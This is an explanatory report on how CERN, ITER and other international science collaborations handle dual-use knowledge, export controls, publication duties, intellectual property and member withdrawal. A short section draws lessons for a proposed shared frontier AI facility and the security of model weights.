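# Dual-use knowledge and member withdrawal in international science collaborations, and the lessons for a shared AI facility

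## What are these collaborations, and what makes their knowledge dual-use?

In an international science collaboration, several states share the cost, staff and equipment of research that few of them could carry out alone. The best known is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Others are ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; the International Space Station; and the large genome projects, in which laboratories in several countries divided the work of reading human and other DNA. All of them use or produce some knowledge that could also be used in a weapons programme or to cause other serious harm. Each member state must therefore decide what the others may learn, and what a state may keep if it leaves or the others cut it off.

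### The four cases

CERN and ITER are treaty organisations, which means the members of each created a new legal body to build and run a facility. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives CERN legal personality in its members' territories and a council in which each member state has one vote. Twelve states founded CERN, and Cernipedia's *CERN Member States* lists 25 members as of February 2026.

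ITER's seven members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris. Council votes are weighted in proportion to contributions, although some decisions need unanimity. Members contribute partly in kind, through components, services and staff, so much of the sensitive engineering takes place in their own factories.

The space station has no such central body. Each partner, the agreement's term for a full party, owns and registers the parts it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. The United States leads overall management. Under the agreement, eleven European governments together count as one partner. The Government of Canada reproduced the agreement's text in its *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999).

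Genome projects are organized even more loosely. The Human Genome Project, the largest early one, was based on agreements among public funders, a British charity and the laboratories that did the sequencing.

| Case | Purpose | Founded | Members | Legal form | Who owns the facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Fundamental research in particle physics | Convention signed 1953, in force 1954 | 25 states | Treaty organisation | CERN, which builds and runs its laboratories |
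| ITER | To show that fusion energy is feasible for peaceful purposes | Agreement signed 2006, in force 2007 | China, Euratom (the EU's nuclear energy community), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Treaty organisation | The ITER Organization, which can hold property; Euratom, as host, provides site support |
| International Space Station | An inhabited civil laboratory in low orbit | Agreement signed 1998, after a first one in 1988 without Russia | Five partners: Canada, Europe, Japan, Russia, United States (15 states in all) | Partnership under a treaty | Each partner owns the parts it supplies |
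| Human Genome Project | To read the full human DNA sequence | 1990 (completed 2003) | Laboratories in six countries | Agreements among funders and laboratories | No common facility; each laboratory keeps its own machines |

These differences in ownership affect what a partner has to reveal. A space agency that owns its module can keep most of the drawings to itself and tell the others only what they need to connect to it. At ITER, one organisation must operate, repair and eventually dismantle the machine that contains all the parts, so its staff need to know how the parts work.

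### What dual-use covers

Something is dual-use if people can use it both for civilian purposes and for weapons or other serious harm. European Union law defines the term more narrowly, as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including any use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guidance for research bodies, acknowledges that scientists often use the term more broadly, for any unethical misuse of research. The difference matters in genomics, where a result could be dangerous without matching an entry on a control list.

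Much dual-use research looks harmless. The Commission's examples of work that could trigger controls include a camera sensor for surveying crops, an underwater vessel that collects data in the deep sea, and a drone that sprays to combat a mosquito-borne virus. Another example, altering a cattle virus so that it can infect people, is more plainly alarming.

In a collaboration, sensitivity can attach to four separate things:

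- Equipment: magnets, chips, rocket engines, laboratory instruments.
- Technical data: the drawings, specifications, software and know-how that someone needs to design, make or operate the equipment.
- Published results: measurements, sequences and papers that anyone can read.
- What people know: the skill and judgement that engineers and scientists carry in their heads and take with them to the next job.

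Governments find equipment the easiest of these to control because it has to physically cross a border. They worry more about knowledge. According to the Commission's guidance, a country that obtains one controlled machine may manage to copy parts of it, but a country that learns how to develop and produce the machine can make as many as it wants. Equipment can also be lent abroad and returned, whereas the Commission regards exported technology as almost impossible to recover. This is the main difficulty when a member leaves a collaboration, because the member's engineers will still know how a borrowed instrument works after they return it.

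### How export control works

Export control is national law (in the EU, partly EU-wide law) that requires permission to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The lists come largely from international agreements. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and the controls of four supplier groups, which cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms and related technology.

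Each item on the EU list has a code. In 9A012.a, the entry for certain drones, the 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion and the A for complete systems, equipment and components. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. Only an item's technical characteristics decide whether it falls under an entry. A researcher's peaceful intentions matter only later, when the authority considers who will use the item, and for what, before granting or refusing a licence.

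The thresholds can be exact. One entry covers analogue-to-digital converter chips with a resolution of at least 16 bits and a rate above 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach that speed, but not that resolution, falls outside the control on related technology, because the control covers only information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the listed performance. The test for nuclear goods is broader and covers any specific information directly associated with a listed item.

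An EU export licence may cover a single recipient, several recipients or countries, or the whole of a specified large project. General authorisations allow exports of certain items to certain friendly countries without an individual application. Within the EU, most listed items move freely, and only the most sensitive need a licence. Authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item when they suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo.

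Under EU law, an email, a shared folder that someone outside the Union can open, or a phone call describing a controlled process can each be an export. US law also covers releases inside the country. Under *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US dual-use controls, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. SLAC, a US national accelerator laboratory, warns its staff in *Deemed Export* that a release can happen when a visitor reads specifications, talks with a colleague or receives hands-on training with controlled equipment. The EU's controls on technical assistance are a partial counterpart, and can apply to a resident of a non-EU country who is in the Union temporarily.

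Such conversations are much of what an international laboratory exists for, and it could hardly function if every one of them needed a licence. Most do not, partly because most research never comes near a listed threshold and partly because of an exemption.

### The exemption for fundamental research

The American version of the exemption dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a great deal of technology had leaked, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. The Reagan administration then issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), or NSDD-189. It applies to federally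 funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

Under the directive, the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and agencies should consider whether to do so before awarding a grant. To prevent a category between classified and unrestricted research, the directive bars officials from restricting unclassified results unless a statute provides for it.

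NSDD-189 is a policy directive, but the exemption that researchers rely on day to day is in the export regulations. It is a Bureau of Industry and Security rule on technology or software that "arises during, or results from, fundamental research". Under the January 2025 text, such technology is outside the dual-use regulations if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A sponsor may review a draft first to protect a patent or remove its own proprietary information. But once an institution decides to restrict results, the ordinary controls apply to them again. Berkeley Lab, another US national laboratory, tells its researchers that they also lose the exemption if they accept limits on the citizenship of the project team.

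The exemption's second limit is that it covers the results of research but not the controlled technology used to produce them. A university can publish a finding freely and still need a licence to show a foreign student that technology.

European law is stricter on several points. It exempts "basic scientific research", but the European Commission's guidance generally reserves that label for the two lowest steps of a nine-step scale of technological maturity. The guidance leaves the third and fourth steps to case-by-case judgement and excludes anything higher. The law also exempts information already in the public domain, but an intention to publish is not enough, and publishing controlled technology for the first time may itself be illegal. In a transatlantic collaboration, an American university could therefore be free to share an applied result that its European partner would need a licence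 to export.

CERN's equipment can be subject to export controls even when the results it helps produce are not. Electronics close to the particle beams have to survive heavy radiation. Chips built to withstand a total dose of 5,000 gray or more, roughly a thousand times what would kill a person, are on the control lists because they would also suit a military satellite or a weapon that must keep working near a nuclear explosion. CERN's shipping instructions for the experiments, *Meyrin_exp_US*, refer to a Swiss export licence for temporary shipments of such chips. Staff may not use that licence for Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Armenia or Moldova, or for countries under Swiss sanctions. The physics paper that reports what the detector measured needs no licence, because nobody could build the chip from it.

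A paper on how to design the chip might be subject to export controls. The Commission's guidance gives a similar example, in which a researcher wants to send an American journal an article containing controlled technology for signal analysers. The EU's general authorisation covers exports of that technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because they know the journal will make the article available worldwide. They can either cut or restrict the controlled passages or apply for an individual licence. Such cases seem uncommon, since the guidance also notes that papers as a whole rarely meet the threshold.

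The exemption has lasted in the United States, but it has been under strain. In 2008 the Defense Department had to tell its agencies to stop putting security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research (FAS, *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*). The directive was still current in March 2026, but the law firm Mayer Brown saw growing pressure to narrow it, mostly out of concern about China (*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, 2026). One bill before Congress would deny federal money for fundamental research with Chinese universities that support national defence. A failed amendment was aimed at the knowledge researchers take with them when they leave. It would have required universities doing certain Pentagon-funded research to track departed researchers and report any later work for designated foreign entities.

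### Why AI planners look to these cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With hosted access, users send queries to a model on the facility's computers and never receive the weights.

Export law has not settled how to treat any of this. In January 2025 the US government created a control-list entry, 4E091, which classed certain model weights as "technology" in the computer category. The entry was part of a wider rule that the government never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded that rule in November 2026, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026),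 by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the entry for weights among the parts removed. US law therefore has no list entry written for trained models at the moment. The new rule instead tightens control of computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

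Several academics and policymakers have proposed a shared AI laboratory modelled on CERN. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that CERN let states build machines on a scale none could have reached alone, and that its treaty status and government funding make it less exposed to political pressure than a national laboratory would be. But it also points out that most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which are rivals, and that outside researchers might need to copy a company's model to test it properly, which could put the model's security at risk.

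The CERN comparison is limited on that second worry, because CERN's main product is physics that it can publish. A facility that trained frontier models would hold weights that its members might not dare to publish and might not want a departing member to take home. ITER and the space station are probably closer precedents here, because rival states in those projects share engineering they would rather not give away.

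## How has CERN published its results and stayed out of military work?

The governments that founded CERN chose a part of nuclear science with few military secrets, so they gave up little by promising open publication in the treaty. CERN does have some sensitive material, mostly electronics, which it handles through export licences and private contracts.

### Choosing a subject that could be open

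The physicist Louis de Broglie made the first public proposal for a joint European laboratory, which a French official read out at a cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Six months later, at UNESCO's general conference in Florence, the American physicist Isidor Rabi introduced a resolution to encourage regional research laboratories. No one had yet decided what such a laboratory would study.

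Nuclear research at the time could mean work on reactors or on particles. Reactors make plutonium and promised to generate electricity, so governments and companies both had reasons to keep the designs secret. High-energy physicists use accelerators to collide particles and study what comes out. Each accelerated particle carries far more energy than one in a reactor or a bomb, but the machines of the 1950s accelerated too few particles to make useful amounts of nuclear material. Weapons designers also had little use for data on particles that exist for a tiny fraction of a second.

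CERN's founders chose particle physics as its field. The 1953 text of its Convention lists two accelerators, one reaching about 600 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles) and the other more than 10 billion, but no reactor. Article II also confines CERN to the activities it names. The members loosened this in 1971 so that they could add new machines, but the amended Convention still requires every laboratory to be for research on high-energy particles. A majority of members could not vote to add a reactor programme, because that would require an amendment, which every member must accept in writing.

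The motives behind the choice are harder to establish. The blogger Konrad Seifert gives most of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had avoided fission research during the war and turned down a post in Chicago in 1946 because of the secrecy there. Seifert says that Rabi, who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took up Amaldi's plan for reasons of American policy. In his account, a laboratory with a large accelerator would tie West Germany into Western Europe, and leaving out reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to France. Seifert calls his essay a "patchwork of inferences", so its claims about American motives are tentative. But the claim about West Germany is plausible, because Allied occupation law still restricted German nuclear research in the early 1950s and a laboratory with reactors would have been awkward for the country to join.

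### What the Convention requires

One sentence in Article II requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and either to publish the "results" of its experiments and theory or to make them available to everyone in some other way.

Both duties fall on CERN itself, so member states can use its papers however they like, including in their weapons laboratories. The article also sets no deadline for publication, and it is not obvious that magnet drawings or control-system source code count as "results."

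Article III requires members to make it easier to exchange people and relevant scientific and technical information with CERN and with each other, with two exceptions. Each state keeps its own laws on who may enter, live in or leave its territory. And no state has to communicate information it holds, or permit others to, "in so far as it considers" that this would harm its security, which leaves the judgement to that state.

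Together, the two articles let states choose what they bring to CERN but not which results it publishes. A government can keep a secret technique at home, but it cannot use the technique at CERN and then ask CERN to withhold the result. Nor can it instruct CERN's staff to withhold a result, because Article VI bars them from taking instructions from any government.

None of the Convention's twenty articles creates classification levels, security clearances or a review of results for possible harm before publication. The Council decides scientific and technical policy, so it could presumably set up a review. But the Convention would not allow the reviewers to keep a dangerous result secret, because Article II requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Changing that article would require the members' unanimous agreement.

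CERN does review physical dangers. Panels of scientists it commissioned in 2003 and 2008 looked at whether collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator, could produce black holes or other exotic objects that might threaten the Earth. They concluded that the collisions present no danger. The panels were not studying what someone might do with the knowledge gained from the machine.

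The two host states, France and Switzerland, also focus on physical safety. In 2010 they negotiated a joint agreement on radiation to replace their separate ones. Under the draft that CERN (2010) put to its Council, French and Swiss regulators meet CERN at least twice a year, certify its radiation rules and visit the site. CERN must report significant events immediately, and it needs a national permit to import or export radioactive material. The draft preserves each host's right to take "appropriate measures" for its own security, which may include "requesting" that CERN suspend operation of its facilities. That wording leaves it unclear how far a host could insist. The draft does not mention publications.

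### Controlled equipment

Little is public about CERN's export control practice beyond shipping instructions, licences and forms that its engineers have put online for one another. These documents show that CERN's treaty status does not exempt its equipment from national control. CERN applies for licences to the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), the Swiss export control authority. According to *Export Control*, guidance from EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, the law that SECO administers covers dual-use software, technology and information as well as goods.

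According to CERN's *Shipping and Deliveries*, only one service at CERN may import or export anything. But the people with technical knowledge of an item are the first to judge whether it is sensitive. Under CERN's *Attestation classification* (2018), the person technically responsible for a shipment of unlisted goods signs a statement that they have compared the goods' specifications with the Swiss control lists and that no sanctions apply.

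For listed goods, CERN's instructions of October 2024 give its electronics engineers three routes:

1. A standing licence covers any dual-use goods going to 29 named countries, temporarily or permanently.
2. For most other countries, staff can use only the licence for temporary shipments of radiation-tolerant chips, and SECO can ask for proof that the chips came back.
3. Anything else, such as a permanent shipment to a country outside the 29, needs its own licence and an end-user certificate, in which the recipient states what the goods are for.

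Anyone sending radiation-tolerant chips must also declare that nobody will use them in missiles.

The list of 29 countries does not match CERN's membership. Membership gives a state a vote in the Council, but does not make it a trusted destination under Swiss law. Argentina, Japan and New Zealand are on the list but are not members. Israel, Romania, Serbia and Slovakia were members when the instructions appeared but are not on the list. A university in Bratislava could therefore face more paperwork for a CERN chip than one in Buenos Aires.

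The licences also expire. SECO's *Licence générale extraordinaire d'exportation LGE No. 8042828* (2023), which covered temporary shipments, was valid for two years. Individual permits can last as long, even when they name a single recipient. SECO's *Permis d'exportation pour des biens industriels No. 8049778* (2024), for example, allowed CERN to send goods to a physics laboratory at the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City.

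Some equipment needs American permission as well. If an item requires a licence from the US Commerce Department, CERN's engineers must attach the licence to the shipping request and may send the item only temporarily. This is probably because US controls apply to American goods and technology even when they move between two other countries. The same controls apply to US laboratories that work with CERN. Several US national laboratories have been working together on superconducting magnets for an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, and Berkeley Lab's *Research Collaborations Here and Abroad* reminds the lab's researchers that export rules cover the technical information they exchange as well as the hardware they ship. US law also prohibits them from dealing with certain listed people and institutions, even if others in the project may do so.

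CERN's public instructions deal with physical shipments. CERN has published much less about how it treats emailed drawings, controlled software or the use of its computers, although Swiss law could apply to at least the drawings and software.

The record is fuller for chip designs because the manufacturers insist on secrecy. *ASIC Support & Foundry Services* (Caratelli, Kloukinas and Andorno, 2023) explains that, for a recent generation of chips, the manufacturer's standard confidentiality agreement barred institutes from showing technical information to any third party, so they could not design a chip together. CERN therefore negotiated a three-way agreement for particle physics with the manufacturer and IMEC, a Belgian research centre for microelectronics. Institutes that sign it can exchange design files and use a common library of tested, radiation-tolerant components. Each engineer who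 wants access must also sign. By October 2023, 42 institutes had joined.

CERN first negotiated special terms of this kind in 1997, with IBM. The terms are meant to protect trade secrets, but they work much like controlled access, in which only approved people who have signed conditions may see the material. They have not stopped physicists from publishing what their detectors measure.

### What a contract can forbid

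CERN's ownership rules are based on the same preference for openness. Its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) puts spreading a technology ahead of earning money from it when the two conflict. CERN normally keeps ownership of what it develops in its scientific programme. Partners in joint research and development must identify at the outset the technology they bring (background intellectual property), and each should own the results it generates. CERN insists on free use of all results its own research needs. When CERN transfers technology to industry, it gives preference to companies in member states.

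The policy does include a pause before publication. Staff who develop something with commercial potential should tell CERN's knowledge transfer office and not make it public until the office has decided how to protect it. Inventors learn within four weeks whether CERN will seek a patent. CERN may also delay publishing contract research for a reasonable time while a patent application is filed. An organisation could use this pause to screen technology for possible harm, but CERN's specialists check only who owns the technology, whether it has a market and how best to protect it.

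The policy also bars CERN from transferring knowledge for military applications, and CERN's *Fundraising Ethical Policy* rules out donations from the arms industry. The ban on military transfers goes further than Article II because it covers what other people do with CERN's technology. But the ban depends on a contract because, according to CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract*, a contract can prohibit military use and "mere publication" cannot.

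This leaves a large gap, because CERN gives away so much without such a contract. Most of its software contains open-source components from elsewhere, and outside institutes often help to write it. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) recommends an open-source licence in most such cases. An owner who releases software this way can no longer decide who uses it or for what, and the policy concludes that the clause on non-military use "cannot be enforced". CERN also cannot revoke the licence later. The policy gives several reasons for choosing a proprietary licence instead, including a commercial partner's interest and a development team's wish to keep control of the code, but it does not include military risk.

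CERN was most open with the World Wide Web, which was invented there. On 30 April 1993 it gave up its intellectual property rights to the basic Web software and put it in the public domain, so that anyone could use, copy and change it. CERN could therefore attach no conditions, and armed forces were as free to adopt the Web as everyone else. It released a later version under an open licence, which let it keep the copyright. Until around the end of the 1990s, CERN passed on most of its expertise less visibly. The main channels were collaboration agreements and purchasing contracts, through which companies learned by building what CERN ordered, according to *CERN aims to enhance technology transfer to industry*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

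CERN later wrote a licence for sharing the designs of physical equipment. In *CERN Open Hardware Licence*, Ayass compares it to a free software licence because anyone may study a design, modify it and pass it on. According to *The CERN Open Hardware Licence*, one aim was to let CERN track where its electronics designs went and ensure it got credit for them. The licence can do more in this respect than a journal article, but the accepted definition of open-source hardware forbids restrictions on the field of use, so CERN cannot use the licence to exclude military users either.

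### Opening the data

For most of CERN's history, making results available meant publishing papers. The data behind the papers stayed with the collaborations that had built the detectors. In December 2020 the four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider agreed on a common open data policy, which distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What it contains | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results and the data that directly support them | Everyone, through open-access publication |
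| 2 | Small samples selected for teaching and outreach | Everyone |
| 3 | Calibrated data good enough for new research, with the software to use it | Everyone, in stages, starting about five years after collection |
| 4 | Raw signals from the detectors | In general only the collaboration |

The delay at level 3 gives the physicists who built and ran an experiment time to analyse its data first. Raw data stay closed mainly because they are enormous and hard to interpret without the collaboration's expertise and software. Neither restriction exists for security reasons. After release, nobody can take the data back from a state that leaves CERN or, like Russia in 2024, loses its cooperation agreement.

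### The charge that the research is military anyway

Since the 1980s two Geneva-based physicists, André Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni, have argued that the line between CERN's work and military work is much less clear than Article II implies, because a laboratory that takes no military orders can still do research that weapons designers want. Their best-known concern is antimatter, which CERN makes in minute quantities for research and which releases a great deal of energy when it meets ordinary matter. Gsponer and Hurni argued that small amounts might one day trigger nuclear explosions, and that armed forces were interested in the research for this reason. They also saw military uses for accelerators, such as producing nuclear materials.

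CERN usually answers concerns about antimatter weapons by pointing to how little antimatter it has made. If CERN could collect all of it and annihilate it at once, the energy would run a light bulb for a few minutes. Making antimatter also takes vastly more energy than it releases, and storing even small amounts is very difficult. More generally, Article II forbids work for military requirements, but it does not require that research have no military use, which no laboratory could guarantee. Because CERN publishes its results, no single government has them to itself.

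The reply about the quantity of antimatter seems convincing for any weapon now foreseeable, though it would weaken if someone found a far more efficient way to make and store antimatter. The critics have a better case on equipment. By controlling exports of radiation-tolerant chips, governments have in effect agreed that some of what particle physicists build has military value. Also, although open publication gives every state the same papers, a country that already has weapons laboratories is better placed to exploit a new accelerator technique than one that has none.

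Physicists elsewhere also worry about the line between civilian and military research. *Need for Civil Clauses*, a collection about keeping research institutions to civilian purposes, includes an essay by the theorist John Ellis on CERN's rule and one by Alexander Glazov on the risks of military secrecy at DESY, the German accelerator laboratory where he works.

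## How does ITER share fusion technology among rival states?

CERN's founders avoided most conflicts over secrecy by choosing a subject with little military value. ITER's members could not avoid them as easily, because a fusion machine needs tritium, powerful magnets and other things that governments already control. The members also include the United States, China, Russia and India, which may one day compete to sell fusion power plants. The ITER agreement gives each member broad rights to use what the project develops, but also lets each refuse a transfer that its own export laws forbid.

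### What is sensitive in a fusion machine

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold an extremely hot gas of hydrogen away from the walls. The fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they release energy and a fast neutron. Public control lists cover several things that such a machine needs or resembles:

- Tritium: weapons designers use it to boost fission bombs. US controls cover tritium itself, plants that produce or handle it, and some of the equipment inside them, such as refrigeration units that reach 23 kelvin (-250°C) and remove more than 150 watts of heat.
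- Materials: lithium-6 turns into tritium when neutrons strike it, and beryllium, which ITER originally planned to use for the chamber's inner wall, reflects neutrons inside a weapon.
- Neutron sources: the lists include compact generators that fuse deuterium and tritium. Neutrons from any strong source can also turn uranium into plutonium.
- High-power components: some superconducting magnets and very steady power supplies are on the lists because they can also serve in plants that separate uranium isotopes.

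*Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D* (Hollis and Maynard, 2015) checks fusion research at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory that also designs tritium systems for ITER, against the US export control list. Most entries were not relevant, many because they cover equipment or materials, which the researchers did not expect to ship. The relevant entries covered technology, meaning the information needed to develop or use a listed item. Los Alamos held one export licence to share development work on tritium refrigeration and storage with ITER, and another to share a hazard analysis of ITER's tritium plant.

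Other tritium technology needs no such licence. In October 2007, two days after a request for a ruling, the US Commerce Department classified the system that recovers unburnt deuterium and tritium from ITER's exhaust as EAR99, covering both the equipment and the technology. EAR99 is the class for items that US law regulates but does not list, and they can go to most countries without a licence.

### Why the members thought they could share it

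The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), which asked EU governments to approve the ITER agreement, explains why the agreement needed its own article on peaceful use. Fusion involves no fissionable material, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, does not apply to it, but some of ITER's technologies might be dual-use.

Desai, Hua and colleagues (2025) make this argument at greater length in *Building a path toward global deployment of fusion*. Every nuclear weapon, including a hydrogen bomb, needs uranium or plutonium, and international inspectors already watch those materials closely. A state that learned everything about ITER would still need one of them to build a weapon. Desai and colleagues concede that someone could misuse tritium or a fusion plant's neutrons, but they think export controls and existing rules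 on radioactive materials can deal with this. They have a reason to stress how small the risk is, because they oppose putting fusion companies under the rules for fission reactors, which they believe would cripple the industry. Some participants at American conferences in 2023, however, discussed amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection agreements to cover fusion.

The project's history also made sharing easier. Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States had already worked together on a detailed engineering design, although the United States left in the late 1990s and rejoined the talks only in 2003. China and South Korea also joined in 2003, and India in December 2005. By then the original group jointly owned the basic design, and no country had a working fusion power plant with secrets to protect.

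India's entry may have made a separate promise of peaceful use more important. India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a promise that relied on that treaty would not have bound it.

### The promise of peaceful use

The promise is in Article 20 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, which has six paragraphs:

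1. ITER and its members may use the material, equipment and technology they generate or receive under the agreement only for peaceful purposes. They remain free to use anything they acquired or developed independently for their own purposes.
2. They may not transfer any of it to a third party that would use it to make or acquire nuclear explosives, or "for any non-peaceful purposes".
3. They must take appropriate measures to carry out the article. The Council, in which all members sit, must adopt a policy on peaceful use and non-proliferation and deal with the relevant international bodies.
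4. The members agree to consult one another on any issue that arises.
5. No member has to transfer anything "contrary to national export control or related laws and regulations".
6. The members' rights and duties under other non-proliferation agreements stay the same.

ITER's members have each promised not to use the project's technology in weapons work. This commitment is stricter than the ban on military work in CERN's Convention, which binds only CERN itself.

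The exception for independent work was probably unavoidable. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012), the US project office drew on five national laboratories. Two of them, Los Alamos and Sandia, design nuclear weapons, and a third, Savannah River, supports the supply of tritium for those weapons. The United States could hardly have promised to use all of these laboratories' tritium expertise only for peaceful purposes. But the exception makes a breach hard to prove, because an engineer who works on both fusion and weapons cannot easily say which work they learned a technique from.

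Article 20 does not provide for inspections or penalties, and it does not define "peaceful". If one member suspected another of breaching it, the two would have to consult, and either could then ask the Council's chair to mediate and recommend a solution. They could go to arbitration only if both agreed. When France takes over the machine to dismantle it at the end of ITER's life, it must agree to remain bound by Article 20.

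Paragraph 5 has probably had the most effect on daily work. Akko Maas, then ITER's contact person for export control, told a conference that the paragraph acknowledges the "primacy" of the members' laws (Maas (2013), in *Export Control*). Each government therefore decides what it may send, even when other members need those items or information to build the machine.

The members also considered the possibility that ITER would invent something dangerous. Article 6(7)(x) lets the Council decide whether to propose material, equipment or technology to the international groups that draw up control lists. Those groups make the final decision, and in 2006 not every ITER member belonged to all of them. India, for example, was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

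Controlling a new technology also requires the Council to be unanimous, so any member can block a proposal. On most questions, the Council can vote if it fails to reach consensus. Under the rules drafted in 2006, Euratom had three votes during construction, each other member had one, and a decision needed six of the nine, so no single member could block it. A member might well want to block a new entry on the lists, because it could restrict exports by the member's own companies. ITER's accounts of the working group that discusses these matters cover meetings from 2009 to 2011 and do not mention any proposal.

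### Who owns the inventions, and who may use them

Article 10 requires ITER to publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, after a reasonable time to obtain patents or other protection. ITER and its members must also support the "widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate, and must treat all members equally.

The details are in an annex to the ITER agreement, reproduced in full with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The annex has the same legal force as the rest of the agreement, so a licence under it does not oblige a member to send technical data that its export law forbids. Like CERN's policy, the annex separates background from generated intellectual property. Background is anything a member or company had before the agreement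 took effect or developed outside the project. Both kinds can include trade secrets and know-how, as long as the owner has written them down and kept them confidential.

| Type of intellectual property | Owner | Use in publicly funded fusion research | Use in commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member or its contractor | The member or contractor, as national law decides | Free, permanent licence for ITER and all members | Owner must offer other members a licence on equal terms |
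| Generated by ITER or its staff | ITER | Free, permanent licence for all members | ITER must offer members a licence on equal terms |
| Background, not confidential, and needed for ITER | The existing owner | Free, permanent licence for ITER and all members | Owner must make its best efforts to license it or make the component available |
| Background, confidential, and needed for ITER | The existing owner | Free for ITER's own machine; members may have to pay for a licence or the finished item | Same best efforts |

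Suppose a South Korean company has a contract to make part of the vacuum chamber and invents a better way of joining two metals. The method depends on a heat treatment the company has kept secret for years. The joining method is generated intellectual property, and the heat treatment is confidential background.

The company, or the South Korean government if South Korean law provides for this, may own the joining method in every country. South Korea must give the other members details of the method. Each member receives a free licence that South Korea cannot revoke, and may extend it to laboratories in its own territory for publicly funded fusion research.

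If China later wants its companies to use the method in commercial fusion plants, South Korea must offer a licence. It can charge for the licence, but the terms must be at least as good as those it gives anyone else, including South Korean companies. China may then sub-license Chinese companies for use in China. South Korea may end the licence only if China breaks the contract.

The company can protect the heat treatment much more closely. It must let ITER use the secret free of charge, but only to build, operate, maintain and repair the machine. The company marks the documents as confidential and hands them over under a confidentiality arrangement. If ITER misuses them, it must pay for the damage. Other members do not automatically see the documents. For public research, South Korea must use its best efforts either to license the secret to those members for a fee or to sell them treated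 parts, which they can use without learning how to reproduce the treatment.

The annex encourages but does not require owners to license their inventions for uses outside fusion. South Korea could therefore refuse to license the joining method for submarines or aircraft. Licences to companies in non-member countries must follow rules that the Council adopts unanimously, so each member has some control over whether the technology spreads beyond the group.

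The annex also covers withdrawal, which the agreement has allowed since 2017 for every member except the host, Euratom. Rights and duties under the annex continue after a member leaves, "in particular all granted licenses". The former member may keep using what it has already licensed, and the others may keep using its inventions. The duty to keep secrets also continues. The annex has no explicit rule on whether a former member may receive licences to inventions made after it leaves, but the Council may settle questions the agreement leaves open.

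### Sharing the factory work

A licence gives a member the right to use an invention, but the member's engineers may still not know how to make it. ITER's members gain much of that practical knowledge through in-kind contributions. According to the European Commission, these contributions were to cover more than 80% of the resources for construction. The members split the machine into about 90 packages of components and divided these among themselves. Each member set up a domestic agency, which places contracts with companies and laboratories and delivers the finished parts.

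| Member | Construction | Operation and dismantling |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 5/11 (about 45%) | 34% |
| Japan | 1/11 (about 9%) | 13% |
| United States | 1/11 (about 9%) | 13% |
| China, India, Russia, South Korea | 1/11 each (about 9%) | 10% each |

Official documents also give the construction shares as 50% for Euratom and 10% for each of the other members. These add up to 110% because they include a reserve equal to 10% of the original estimate, which the Council can use by unanimous decision.

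Under ITER's in-kind system, each member pays its own industry to learn how to make parts. Russian factories, for example, developed panels for the chamber's inner wall and had finished testing them by January 2024. If the members had all paid in cash, ITER could have bought most parts from the few companies that already knew how to make them.

Governments treated the work of building ITER as valuable in itself. When Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in 2005, Euratom agreed to give Japanese suppliers contracts worth about 10% of the construction cost and to pay for them as part of its own contribution. The deal gave Japanese companies business and experience.

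Under in-kind procurement, each member learns most about the parts it makes and much less about how other members' manufacturers solved their problems. All seven members end up with companies that can make advanced fusion components, but none learns to build a complete machine from its own share of the work.

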